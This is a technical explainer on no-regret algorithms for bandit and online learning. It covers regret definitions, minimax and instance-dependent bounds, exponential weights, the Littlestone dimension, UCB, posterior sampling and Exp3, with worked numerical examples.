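# No-Regret Algorithms for Interactive Learning, and How Regret Depends on Problem Complexity

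## Regret, feedback and what a no-regret guarantee says

A no-regret algorithm makes a long series of decisions while learning from their results. Its regret is the difference between the total reward the best fixed rule would have earned and the total the algorithm earned. The algorithm comes with a mathematical guarantee that its average regret per decision shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer. The original application was medical trials, where researchers want useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Today websites use such algorithms to choose advertisements and news items, and sellers use them to set prices.

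### The interaction loop

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the standard example of a news website. When a visitor arrives, the site has a little information about them, such as location and demographics, called the *context*. The site picks one headline to show, which is its *action*. The feedback is whether the visitor clicks, and this also determines the reward, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The process repeats with a new visitor each round for T rounds, where T is the *horizon*.

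A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps contexts to actions. "Football for visitors from Manchester, politics for everyone else" is a policy. Without contexts, a policy is a choice of action, and the problem becomes the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

The problem is hard because every action both earns reward and produces data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes one treatment and sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the patient would have responded to another. This is *bandit feedback*, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Under *full feedback*, it sees what every action would have earned. Someone who buys one stock each morning has full feedback, because by evening the price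 changes of all the other stocks are public. Some problems fall in between. A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price, but not whether they would have paid more.

In a *stochastic* environment, outcomes come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. For example, each headline has its own click rate, which never changes. An *adversarial* environment can set the rewards in any way each round, as if an opponent were choosing them. Few websites have such an opponent, but the assumption is useful because it covers any sequence of rewards, including those that result when news goes stale or tastes drift in ways nobody can model. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out that an algorithm that copes with an adversary also copes with a stochastic environment, though perhaps not as well as one designed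 for it.

For larger problems, the learner usually starts from a *model class*, the set of reward functions or environments that it considers possible. The website might model the chance of a click as a linear function of the visitor's age and a few other numbers; each choice of coefficients is one model. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the class. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) call this assumption standard and build their theory on it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, but real environments can violate it.

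### Two formulas for regret

In a stochastic bandit each action $a$ has a mean reward $\mu(a)$. Write $\mu^*$ for the largest of these means and $a_t$ for the action in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If the best headline gets 8 clicks per hundred visitors and the site shows one that gets 5, that round adds 0.03 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicks. With contexts, the expected reward of the best policy in the comparison class takes the place of $\mu^*$.

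An adversarial environment has no fixed means, so the formula counts actual rewards. If $x_t(a)$ is what action $a$ pays in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a_t).$$

The first term is the total reward of the best fixed action, which can be identified only in hindsight. With contexts, the maximum is over policies in the class instead of fixed actions.

A learner facing an adversary has to randomize. Suppose it chooses among ten headlines by a deterministic rule. The adversary can work out which headline comes next, give it reward 0 and give the other nine reward 1. Over T rounds the learner earns nothing, while the rewards of the ten headlines add up to 9T. The best headline would have earned at least the average, so the regret is at least 0.9T. Random choices make this attack impossible, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of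 Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, observe that they are enough to bring regret down to essentially the worst-case level of the stochastic problem.

The two formulas can give slightly different regrets for the same run. Suppose ten fair coins are each tossed once per round for 100 rounds, and a learner collects the result of one coin per round. All the coins are equally good, so the learner's regret is zero by the first formula. But the coin with the most heads will typically show 57 or 58, so a learner that collected 50 heads has a regret of 7 or 8 by the second. According to Foster and Rakhlin, the gap in a stochastic bandit is only of order $\sqrt{T}$. The gap matters more when an adversary reacts to the learner, because a bound on regret against the action that is best in expectation (called *pseudo-regret*) then does not bound the expected regret against the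 action that turned out best.

Regret compares a learner with a fixed action or a class of policies because a comparison with perfect play can fail to separate good algorithms from bad ones. Suppose that in each of T rounds, a fair coin decides which of two headlines gets the click. Perfect foresight would earn T clicks, but every learner earns T/2 on average, so all algorithms have the same expected regret of T/2 against perfect play. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* calls low regret "clearly a hopeless task" without some restriction on the decision sequences in the comparison. Comparing with a fixed action or a class of policies also corrects for how much reward was available, since a low click count may only mean that visitors disliked all the headlines.

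The drawback is that the guarantee only compares the learner with the best option in the class. If a site has ten headlines and all of them are dull, the learner can have zero regret and still get hardly any clicks. A richer class gives a more demanding benchmark, but the learner needs more data to match it.

### What sublinear regret means in numbers

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) defines this as having sublinear expected regret against each fixed action. The term "no-regret" is a little misleading, since total regret usually keeps growing. The table compares an algorithm with ten actions and a regret of exactly $\sqrt{10T}$ to one that loses 0.05 in every round.

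| Rounds | Total regret, $\sqrt{10T}$ | Per round | Per round with linear regret, 0.05T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The linear algorithm is ahead after 1,000 rounds, but the no-regret algorithm catches up at 4,000 rounds and its lead grows from then on. No-regret is therefore a long-run property, and a product with a few hundred users may never reach that point. Progress is also slow, because halving the loss per round takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers the run as a whole, so getting one good policy at the end takes a further step.

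The idea goes back to *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952), which considers two coins of unknown bias and a payment of one dollar per head. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it loses up to 50 cents per toss compared with knowing the better coin. Keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails loses up to 17.2 cents per toss however long the game lasts, so this rule has linear regret. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss goes to zero. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except at prearranged, increasingly rare times reserved for one coin or the other. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins showed that in a fixed stochastic problem regret need grow only logarithmically with T. *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir by Lai and Siegmund (2018), traces the path from that work to the upper-confidence-bound rules that engineers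 use now. Foster and Rakhlin trace the adversarial side, the prediction of arbitrary sequences, to James Hannan and Thomas Cover. David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956, on steering average payoffs in a repeated game towards a target set, also yields no-regret strategies as a special case.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and minimax regret

An upper bound is a limit that one algorithm's regret does not exceed in any environment of the class. A lower bound means that every possible algorithm has at least a given amount of regret in some environment of the class. That environment has to depend on the algorithm. For example, a bandit whose first action gives a reward of 1 and whose other actions give 0 is easy for an algorithm that happens to start with the first action.

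*Minimax regret* is where the two kinds of bound would meet. For a model class $\mathcal{M}$ it is

$$\min_{\text{algorithms}} \; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_M\, R(T),$$

the smallest worst-case expected regret that any algorithm can achieve. Robbins had already written down a version of this for the two coins, as a loss per toss, and remarked that it would be interesting to know its value.

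For $A$ actions with bandit feedback, the minimax regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Foster and Rakhlin give a short proof of the lower bound for rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let action 1 have mean reward $\Delta$ and all the others mean 0, where $\Delta$ is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt{A/T}$. If the algorithm spends at least half its rounds on the other actions, its regret is at least $T\Delta/2$, which is already of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Otherwise the other actions share fewer than $T/2$ rounds, so at least one of them, $j$, gets at most $T/(2(A-1))$ rounds on average, or about 56 with ten actions and 1,000 rounds. Now raise the mean reward of $j$ to $2\Delta$, which makes it the best action. Only the rounds spent on $j$ can reveal the change, and detecting a difference of $2\Delta$ through the noise takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ such rounds. The algorithm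 doesn't try $j$ often enough to detect the change, so it chooses actions much as before and loses at least $\Delta$ in a constant fraction of the rounds, which adds up to order $\sqrt{AT}$.

A bound described as "of order" some quantity omits a constant factor, which can be large or small. The multiple in this proof is at most 1/8, and the regret the proof finally gives is at most $\sqrt{AT}/32$. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 3, compared with 100 in the table above. Bounds like these describe how regret grows with T and A, but they are poor predictors of how much a particular system will lose.

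$O(\cdot)$ means "at most, up to a constant" and $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least, up to a constant". $\tilde{O}(\cdot)$ is an upper bound that also drops logarithmic factors. For example, Slivkins proves a bound of $O(\sqrt{AT\log T})$ for an algorithm that eliminates bad actions one by one, and many papers would write this as $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{AT})$. At 100,000 rounds, the missing factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ is about 3.4, which would turn a loss of 0.01 per round into 0.034.

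Worst-case bounds can also overstate regret. The same algorithm has a second bound, which Slivkins calls *instance-dependent*. It is of order $\log T$ times the sum of $1/\Delta(a)$ over the inferior actions, where $\Delta(a)$ is how far action $a$ falls short of the best. Suppose nine headlines each trail the best one by 0.5. The sum is then 18, and at 100,000 rounds the instance-dependent bound is about 207, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{10T}$ (ignoring constants in both). If the gaps are 0.01, the instance-dependent bound rises above 10,000 and adds nothing to the worst-case bound.

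### Measuring how hard a problem is

The A in $\sqrt{AT}$ is the simplest *complexity measure*, which is a number in a regret bound that can be computed from the model class, the actions and the feedback. If the news site sorts its visitors into 1,000 equally common types and runs a separate ten-headline bandit for each, regret is of order $\sqrt{10 \times 1{,}000 \times T}$. Regret per round then falls to 0.01 only after 100 million visitors, compared with 100,000 for a single bandit. To do better, the learner has to use what it learns about one type of visitor to make choices for others, and a useful complexity measure has to reflect how far the model class allows this.

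The model for such a measure comes from supervised learning, where the learner receives a fixed set of labelled examples and must label new ones. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules on a number line that answer yes above some cutoff can give a single point either label. Given two points, no cutoff labels the lower one yes and the higher one no, so the VC dimension is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, even if the number of possible inputs is infinite, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Choosing the classifier that best fits the data is almost always close to optimal. Foster and colleagues wrote in 2021 that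 interactive learning had no comparable general tools, and that researchers mostly worked out algorithms case by case.

Interactive learning is difficult because the learner's choices determine its data. Suppose there are a million actions, and exactly one gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0, with no noise. The model class has a million members, one for each action that could be the rewarded one. This is a tiny prediction problem, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right model. Under full feedback, the learner finds the rewarded action after one round. Under bandit feedback, each failed try rules out only one action, so if the rewarded action is chosen at random, the learner needs about half a million tries on average. The class and the actions are the same in both cases, so no number computed from the class alone, such as the VC dimension, can correctly predict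 the number of rounds needed in both.

Less artificial classes show the same effect. If the reward is a linear function of an action with d coordinates, Foster and colleagues list the optimal regret as $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. If the negative values of that function are replaced by zero, their lower bound grows like $2^d$, which is over a billion for 30 coordinates. The two classes are about equally hard to fit to a fixed set of examples. But the second function can be flat over most of the action space, and a learner that tries an action in the flat part learns almost nothing about where the reward is.

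This is why Foster and Rakhlin argue that measuring the difficulty of an interactive problem and designing an algorithm for it have to be done together. No single way of exploring is best for every model class. Fitting the data and acting on the best guess works well in supervised learning, but in interactive problems it can lead to linear regret even with only two actions.

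## Learning rules for a small number of actions

Full feedback is the easier case, and the standard algorithm for it is also part of a bandit algorithm described later. In each round, each of N experts makes a recommendation. An expert can be a forecaster, a fixed action or a classifier. Following an expert's recommendation incurs a loss between 0 and 1, which an adversary may choose. After each round, the learner sees the losses of all N experts.

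### Exponential weights

The obvious rule, following the expert with the lowest total loss so far, can be wrong in every round, as an example from Foster and Rakhlin shows. One expert always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the true outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The learner breaks ties in favour of the first expert. In odd rounds the experts are tied, so the learner predicts 0 and is wrong. In even rounds the second expert has made one fewer mistake, so the learner predicts 1 and is wrong again. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while each expert has made only T/2.

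The exponential weights algorithm changes its mind more gradually. In round t it follows expert i with probability

$$q_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the expert's total loss before the round and $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate. Each unit of loss multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$. On the alternating sequence the two weights stay within that factor of each other, so with a small $\eta$ the learner is wrong only slightly more than half the time.

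The proof of the regret bound tracks the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$, which starts at N. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard fact about bounded random variables, implies that if the learner's expected loss in a round is $\ell$, then $\ln W$ falls by at least $\eta\ell - \eta^2/8$. A learner with a large total loss must therefore have seen the total weight collapse. But the total weight can never be less than the weight of the best expert, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that expert's total loss is $L^*$. Putting the two facts together gives

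$$R(T) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. The learning rate is about 0.074, so each extra mistake reduces an expert's weight by 7%, and an expert that has made 50 more mistakes than another has about a fortieth of the other's weight. Going from a thousand experts to a million raises the bound only to 263. The bound can grow this slowly because, under full feedback, the learner sees how every expert does in every round, whether or not it follows that expert.

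For some losses, the regret need not grow with T. Suppose the experts state probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With $\eta = 1$, the learner can predict with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, which is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. The probability that the learner assigns to the whole sequence of outcomes is then the unweighted average of the probabilities that the N experts assign to it. This average is at least 1/N times the best expert's probability, so the regret is at most $\ln N$. For 1,000 experts, this bound is about 6.9 in total for a sequence of any length. Squared error allows a similar bound. Both bounds matter for decision-making algorithms that use a predictor as a component.

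### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

A bound that depends on $\ln N$ is useless for an infinite class, such as all the cutoffs on a line. For yes-or-no classifiers, the *Littlestone dimension* replaces $\ln N$. It is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner in the following game. In each round, the adversary presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then announces the label. The adversary may announce either label, as long as some classifier in the class agrees with every label so far.

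The formal definition of the Littlestone dimension uses a binary tree in which each internal node carries a point and has one branch for yes and one for no. The class *shatters* the tree if every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some classifier in the class, and the dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. If all nodes at the same level had to carry the same point, this would be the VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is at least as large because the adversary can choose each point based on the earlier labels.

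Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that the two descriptions match, a result that *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) uses as its starting point. His *standard optimal algorithm* keeps the set of classifiers that agree with the labels so far. Given a new point, it splits them into those that answer yes and those that answer no, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) includes a short proof that each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining set. The two groups cannot both have the full dimension d, because joining their shattered trees under the new point would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. The algorithm therefore makes at most d mistakes on a class of dimension d.

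For cutoffs, the adversary can force mistakes by binary search. With N + 1 possible positions, it picks a point near the middle of those still possible and declares the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves about half of them. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves that the Littlestone dimension is $\lfloor \log_2(N+1) \rfloor$ and the VC dimension is 1. If the cutoff can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the interval forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the adversary labels each midpoint by a fair coin flip, every learner, even a randomized one, is wrong half the time on average. Some cutoff still agrees with all the labels, so the expected regret is T/2.

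The VC dimension of 1 is still the right measure of complexity when the points come from a fixed distribution. The learner can put its cutoff anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" seen so far, and new points rarely land in that gap, whereas the adversary picks every point from inside it.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that researchers usually read the Littlestone dimension as a negative result, since it is infinite even for a class as simple as cutoffs on a line. That is fair for the worst case, but the dimension is infinite only if precision is unlimited. With a million distinguishable points, it is only 19. Intervals, such as the band of readings in which an alarm should ring, are not much harder to learn. Daga and Ramu (2026) calculated their exact dimension in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* For 1,000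 possible readings, it is 18, compared with 9 for a cutoff. They also found that the natural method, waiting for a first positive example and then searching for each end separately, isn't always optimal. On seven points, an adversary can force it to make five mistakes, while an optimal method makes at most four.

These mistake counts assume that some classifier is perfect. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proved that without this assumption the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which removed a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ from a 2009 bound. Ashkezari and Ben-David extended the result from two labels to any number, even infinitely many.

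Exponential weights can also handle such classes if it is given a finite list of experts. Ashkezari and Ben-David start from a list devised by earlier researchers. It has one expert for every set of at most d rounds, which runs the standard optimal algorithm but updates only in those rounds. For any data, some expert on the list makes at most d more mistakes than the best classifier. There are at most $(eT/d)^d$ experts, so $d\ln(eT/d)$ replaces $\ln N$. This gives the right rate up to a logarithmic factor, and most of their paper is about removing that factor.

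### How greedy choice fails with two actions

Under bandit feedback, the learner can learn about an action only by taking it. Foster and Rakhlin give a two-action example in which always taking the action with the best average reward so far fails. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is higher by 1/4 per round.

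The greedy learner tries each action once. With probability 1/4, action 2 gives a reward of 0. The learner then takes action 1, whose average reward is always 1/2, and never returns to action 2 to correct its misleading average of 0. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 2,500. Even if the first try of action 2 gives a reward, later zeros can lower its average to 1/2 or below. Including those cases, the learner eventually gets stuck on action 1 with probability 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how it breaks ties.

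If the learner could see both rewards in every round, greedy choice would do well here, since the average for action 2 would soon settle near 3/4. It fails because the learner sees only the reward of the action it chooses. Greedy choice does work in some forms of learning from human preferences.

### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest fix is to force some exploration. In each round, *epsilon-greedy* takes a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the action with the best average.

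The regret of $\varepsilon$-greedy has two parts. The random rounds contribute at most $\varepsilon T$ in total. In the other rounds, the loss depends on the error in the averages. By round $t$, random exploration alone has sampled each action about $\varepsilon t/A$ times, so this error is roughly $\sqrt{A/(\varepsilon t)}$. Over $T$ rounds this adds up to order $\sqrt{AT/\varepsilon}$. More exploration raises the first part and lowers the second. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = (A/T)^{1/3}$, where each is $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ (up to logarithms).

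With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that means exploring a tenth of the time, which gives a regret of order 1,000. Exploring uniformly for a fixed period and then committing to the best-looking action gives the same rate. Both methods waste rounds because they explore clearly bad actions as much as actions that might be the best.

### Upper confidence bounds

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm explores an action only while it might still be the best. If $\hat\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of action a over the $n_t(a)$ times the learner has taken it, UCB takes the action with the largest value of

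$$U_t(a) = \hat\mu_t(a) + b_t(a), \qquad b_t(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2AT^2/\delta)}{n_t(a)}}.$$

The bonus $b_t(a)$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action's true mean lies within the bonus of its observed average in every round. The algorithm follows the principle of *optimism*, choosing the action that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. This principle extends to large model classes, with more work.

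In the two-action example, suppose again that action 2 gives a reward of 0 the first time. Its average is 0, but its bonus is as large as action 1's was after one try. UCB takes action 1 once more, which shrinks that action's bonus, and then returns to action 2 in the next round.

The regret bound takes two steps. For the first, suppose that all the confidence intervals are valid, and let $a^*$ be the best action. Then

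$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(a_t) \le U_t(a^*) - \mu(a_t) \le U_t(a_t) - \mu(a_t) \le 2b_t(a_t).$$

The first inequality holds because the upper bound for $a^*$ is valid, the second because UCB took the action with the largest upper bound, and the third because the average for $a_t$ is at most one bonus above its true mean. So the loss in any round is at most the width of the confidence interval for the action taken. The learner can therefore lose a lot in a round only by taking an action it has little data on, and taking that action gives it more data.

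The second step shows that the widths can't stay large for long. The bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$. The total over all actions is largest when the learner plays each action $T/A$ times, which gives $2A\sqrt{T/A} = 2\sqrt{AT}$. The bonus also has a logarithmic factor, so the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT\ln(AT/\delta)}$.

The constants in this proof are poor. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, an action tried 100 times still has a bonus of 0.7, though rewards only range from 0 to 1. Adding up the widths gives a regret bound of about 8,800, while the most any algorithm could lose is 10,000. Over ten million rounds, the bound falls to about 3.5% of the maximum reward per round. The proof shows how regret grows, but a practitioner who used these exact bonuses would explore far more than necessary. Foster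 and Rakhlin mention that a finer construction of the intervals removes the logarithm from the bound.

### Posterior sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a different way to explore, with clinical trials in mind. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible environments, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reward. *Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, takes each action with the probability that it is best given the data so far.

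In the two-action example, suppose the learner knows that action 1 gives a reward of 1/2 but considers every success rate for action 2 equally likely. After action 2 fails once, the probability that its success rate is above 1/2 is 1/4, so posterior sampling tries it again with probability 1/4. That probability drops to 1/8 if the action fails again and returns to 1/2 if it succeeds. Early failures can make posterior sampling choose a good action less often for a while, but the probability of choosing it never reaches zero.

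If the environment is drawn from the learner's prior, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$, about 480 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds. The proof measures how much each round reveals about which action is best, rather than using confidence intervals. The learner chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, so it can't keep believing that an action is likely to be best without testing it. Foster and Rakhlin use this to show that the expected regret in a round is at most $\sqrt{A \times \text{information gained}}$. The learner can gain at most $\ln A$ units of information in total, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over A actions. The bound on total regret is largest when this information is spread evenly over the T rounds, which gives $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$.

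This guarantee is an average over environments and depends on the prior being correct. For ordinary bandits, posterior sampling also has worst-case guarantees when the learner uses a sufficiently uninformative prior, but these need a different proof. According to Foster and Rakhlin, the Bayesian argument, unlike the worst-case one, carries over to much richer problems.

### Exp3 for adversarial rewards

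UCB is deterministic, so an adversary can exploit it. It also relies on averages of past rewards, which are of little use if the adversary can change the rewards at will. Exponential weights has neither problem, but it needs the losses of all the actions, and a bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose.

*Exp3*, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", fills in the missing losses with estimates. The loss of an action is 1 minus its reward, and $p_t(a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in round $t$. If the learner takes $a$, Exp3 estimates its loss as the observed loss divided by $p_t(a)$. It estimates the loss of every other action as 0. For example, if the learner takes an action with probability 0.1 and that action's loss is 0.6, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it is 0.6 on average. The estimate is correct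 on average for every action, including the ones the learner didn't take. Exp3 then runs exponential weights on these estimates as if they were real losses.

The estimates are noisier than the true losses. In the full-feedback proof, the term $\eta T/8$ came from the spread of losses that lie between 0 and 1, but the estimates can be far larger than 1. The average square of the estimate for action a is at most $1/p_t(a)$. The learner weights each action by $p_t(a)$, so the weighted sum of these averages over all actions is at most A. The term therefore grows from order $\eta T$ to order $\eta AT$, and with the best learning rate the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$. This holds for any sequence of losses that the adversary fixes in advance.

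The table evaluates the bounds for ten actions. It leaves out constant factors for epsilon-greedy, UCB and Exp3, and treats $\delta$ as a constant.

| Rule | Feedback | Environment | Regret bound | 10,000 rounds | 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | Full | Adversarial | $\sqrt{T\ln A/2}$ | 107 | 3,400 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Bandit | Stochastic | $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}\ln^{1/3}(AT)$ | 2,300 | 264,000 |
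| UCB | Bandit | Stochastic | $\sqrt{AT\ln(AT)}$ | 1,070 | 43,000 |
| Posterior sampling | Bandit | Drawn from a known prior | $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$ | 480 | 15,200 |
| Exp3 | Bandit | Adversarial | $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$ | 480 | 15,200 |

Exp3 has a smaller worst-case bound than UCB even though it handles a harder environment, but the two bounds differ only in their logarithmic factors. UCB is useful on problems where some actions are clearly better than others.

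### The lower bound of order √(AT)

The earlier proof that no bandit rule can beat order $\sqrt{AT}$ regret in the worst case starts with a problem where action 1 is slightly the best, then improves whichever other action the algorithm tries least. A numerical example shows why the algorithm can't detect this change.

Suppose an algorithm chooses among ten actions for 10,000 rounds, and rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. Action 1 has mean reward 0.004 and the others have mean 0. If the algorithm plays action 1 in at most half the rounds, its regret is at least 20. If it plays action 1 more often, some other action j gets at most 556 rounds on average. A second environment differs only in that action j has mean 0.008.

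The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the evidence that could distinguish the two environments. It adds up over rounds, and only rounds spent on j contribute. For Gaussian rewards of variance 1, each such round adds half the squared difference in means, which is 0.000032, so 556 rounds give about 0.018. The algorithm's behaviour in the two environments can then differ by at most the square root of this, about 0.13. In the first environment it spent less than 6% of its rounds on j, so in the second it spends less than 19%. In the remaining 81% or more, it takes an action at least 0.004 worse than j, and so loses at least 32 in total. The algorithm therefore loses at least 20 in one of the two environments.

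Twenty is far below the 480 in the table, but both figures grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If an algorithm knew in advance which action might be the improved one, it could concentrate its tests on that action, and the bound would not depend on the number of actions. With full feedback, all 10,000 rounds would provide evidence about j, 18 times as much as the bandit learner gets, and the optimal regret would depend on A only logarithmically.

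### Regret on a fixed problem

The environments in that proof have a smaller gap between the best two actions as T grows. At 10,000 rounds the gap is 0.004. The click rates of two real headlines don't depend on T, so once the learner has enough data to tell the headlines apart, it can nearly stop making mistakes.

Lai and Robbins determined how many mistakes remain. Their bound covers algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. Some such condition is necessary, since an algorithm that always takes action 1 has no regret at all when action 1 happens to be the best. Write $\Delta(a)$ for the gap between action a and the best action, and $\mathrm{KL}(a, a^*)$ for the divergence between their reward distributions. For standard families of distributions with one unknown parameter, such as clicks or Gaussian rewards of known variance,

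$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,R(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\mathrm{KL}(a,a^*)}.$$

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, each term is $2/\Delta(a)$, so regret grows like $\ln T$ divided by the gaps.

The logarithm comes from another pair of environments. Action a is inferior in the first and slightly better than all the others in the second. An algorithm that wrongly gives up on a in the second environment loses a fixed amount in nearly every remaining round, for a total loss of order T. To keep regret low there, it must make this error with probability of only about 1/T. Each test of a provides about $\mathrm{KL}(a,a^*)$ of evidence, so reaching that confidence takes about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}(a,a^*)$ tests.

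If 8% of visitors click one headline and 5% click another, the divergence is about 0.007. Over a million visitors, the formula gives about 2,000 showings of the worse headline, which lose 59 clicks. Picking headlines at random would lose 15,000. The theorem describes the limit of large T, so 59 is a rough guide and not a strict minimum for a million visitors.

UCB also has logarithmic regret on a fixed problem, as the first step of its proof shows. It takes an inferior action only while the gap is at most $2b_t(a)$, so it takes that action at most about $8\ln(2AT^2/\delta)/\Delta(a)^2$ times. Each time adds $\Delta(a)$ to the regret, for a total of at most about $8\ln(2AT^2/\delta)/\Delta(a)$. For the two headlines with $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 8,500 clicks, well over a hundred times the Lai–Robbins figure. Much of the excess arises because UCB's bonus must be large enough for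 any rewards between 0 and 1, while clicks at a rate of 5% vary much less than the worst case. KL-UCB, a refinement, builds its intervals from the KL divergence instead, and Foster and Rakhlin report that it attains the Lai–Robbins constant.

The logarithmic bound is consistent with the one of order $\sqrt{AT}$. If all the gaps are about $\sqrt{A/T}$, the sum of $\ln T/\Delta(a)$ over the inferior actions is about $\sqrt{AT}\,\ln T$, which is the worst-case rate with an extra logarithmic factor. Gaps of that size are the hardest for the learner, because larger gaps are easier to detect and choosing the wrong action adds very little regret when the gaps are smaller.

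## Optimistic exploration and the eluder dimension

The bandit guarantees for UCB and Exp3 grow with the number of actions, so they are useless when there are more actions than rounds. A doctor who sets the doses of five drugs, at ten levels each, has 100,000 possible combinations and will never see that many patients. The learner has to infer the rewards of untried actions from the rewards it has observed, which is possible only if the model class links the rewards of different actions.

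### A small model class is not enough

In supervised learning, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The earlier example of a million actions with a single rewarded one shows that the analogous regret bound, of order $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$, is impossible here, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of reward functions in the class $\mathcal{F}$. In Foster and Rakhlin's version of the example, the good action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 1/2.

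Over 100,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$ is about 1,200, but if the good action is chosen at random, every learner has expected regret of at least about 47,500. A regret bound for large action sets therefore needs, besides $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$, a measure of how much the reward of one action reveals about the others.

### Confidence sets from least squares

UCB keeps an interval around each action's average reward. An untried action has no average, so the general version of the algorithm keeps a set of models instead. After each round, it computes how well every model fits the rewards seen so far and keeps those that fit nearly as well as the best:

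$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{i<t} (f(a_i) - r_i)^2 \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i<t} (g(a_i) - r_i)^2 + \beta^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the action and reward in round $i$. For rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin use $\beta^2 = 8\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$. The allowance $\beta^2$ is necessary because rewards are noisy, so a wrong model can fit them better than the true one by luck. For any one wrong model, the probability is at most $\delta$ that its total squared error ever falls more than $8\ln(1/\delta)$ below the true model's. To cover all the wrong models at once, they replace $\delta$ with $\delta/|\mathcal{F}|$.

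With high probability, then, the true model stays in the set throughout, and every model in the set predicts the true means of the past actions with a total squared error of at most $4\beta^2$. For 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 317, so after 10,000 rounds each surviving model has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.18 on the actions taken.

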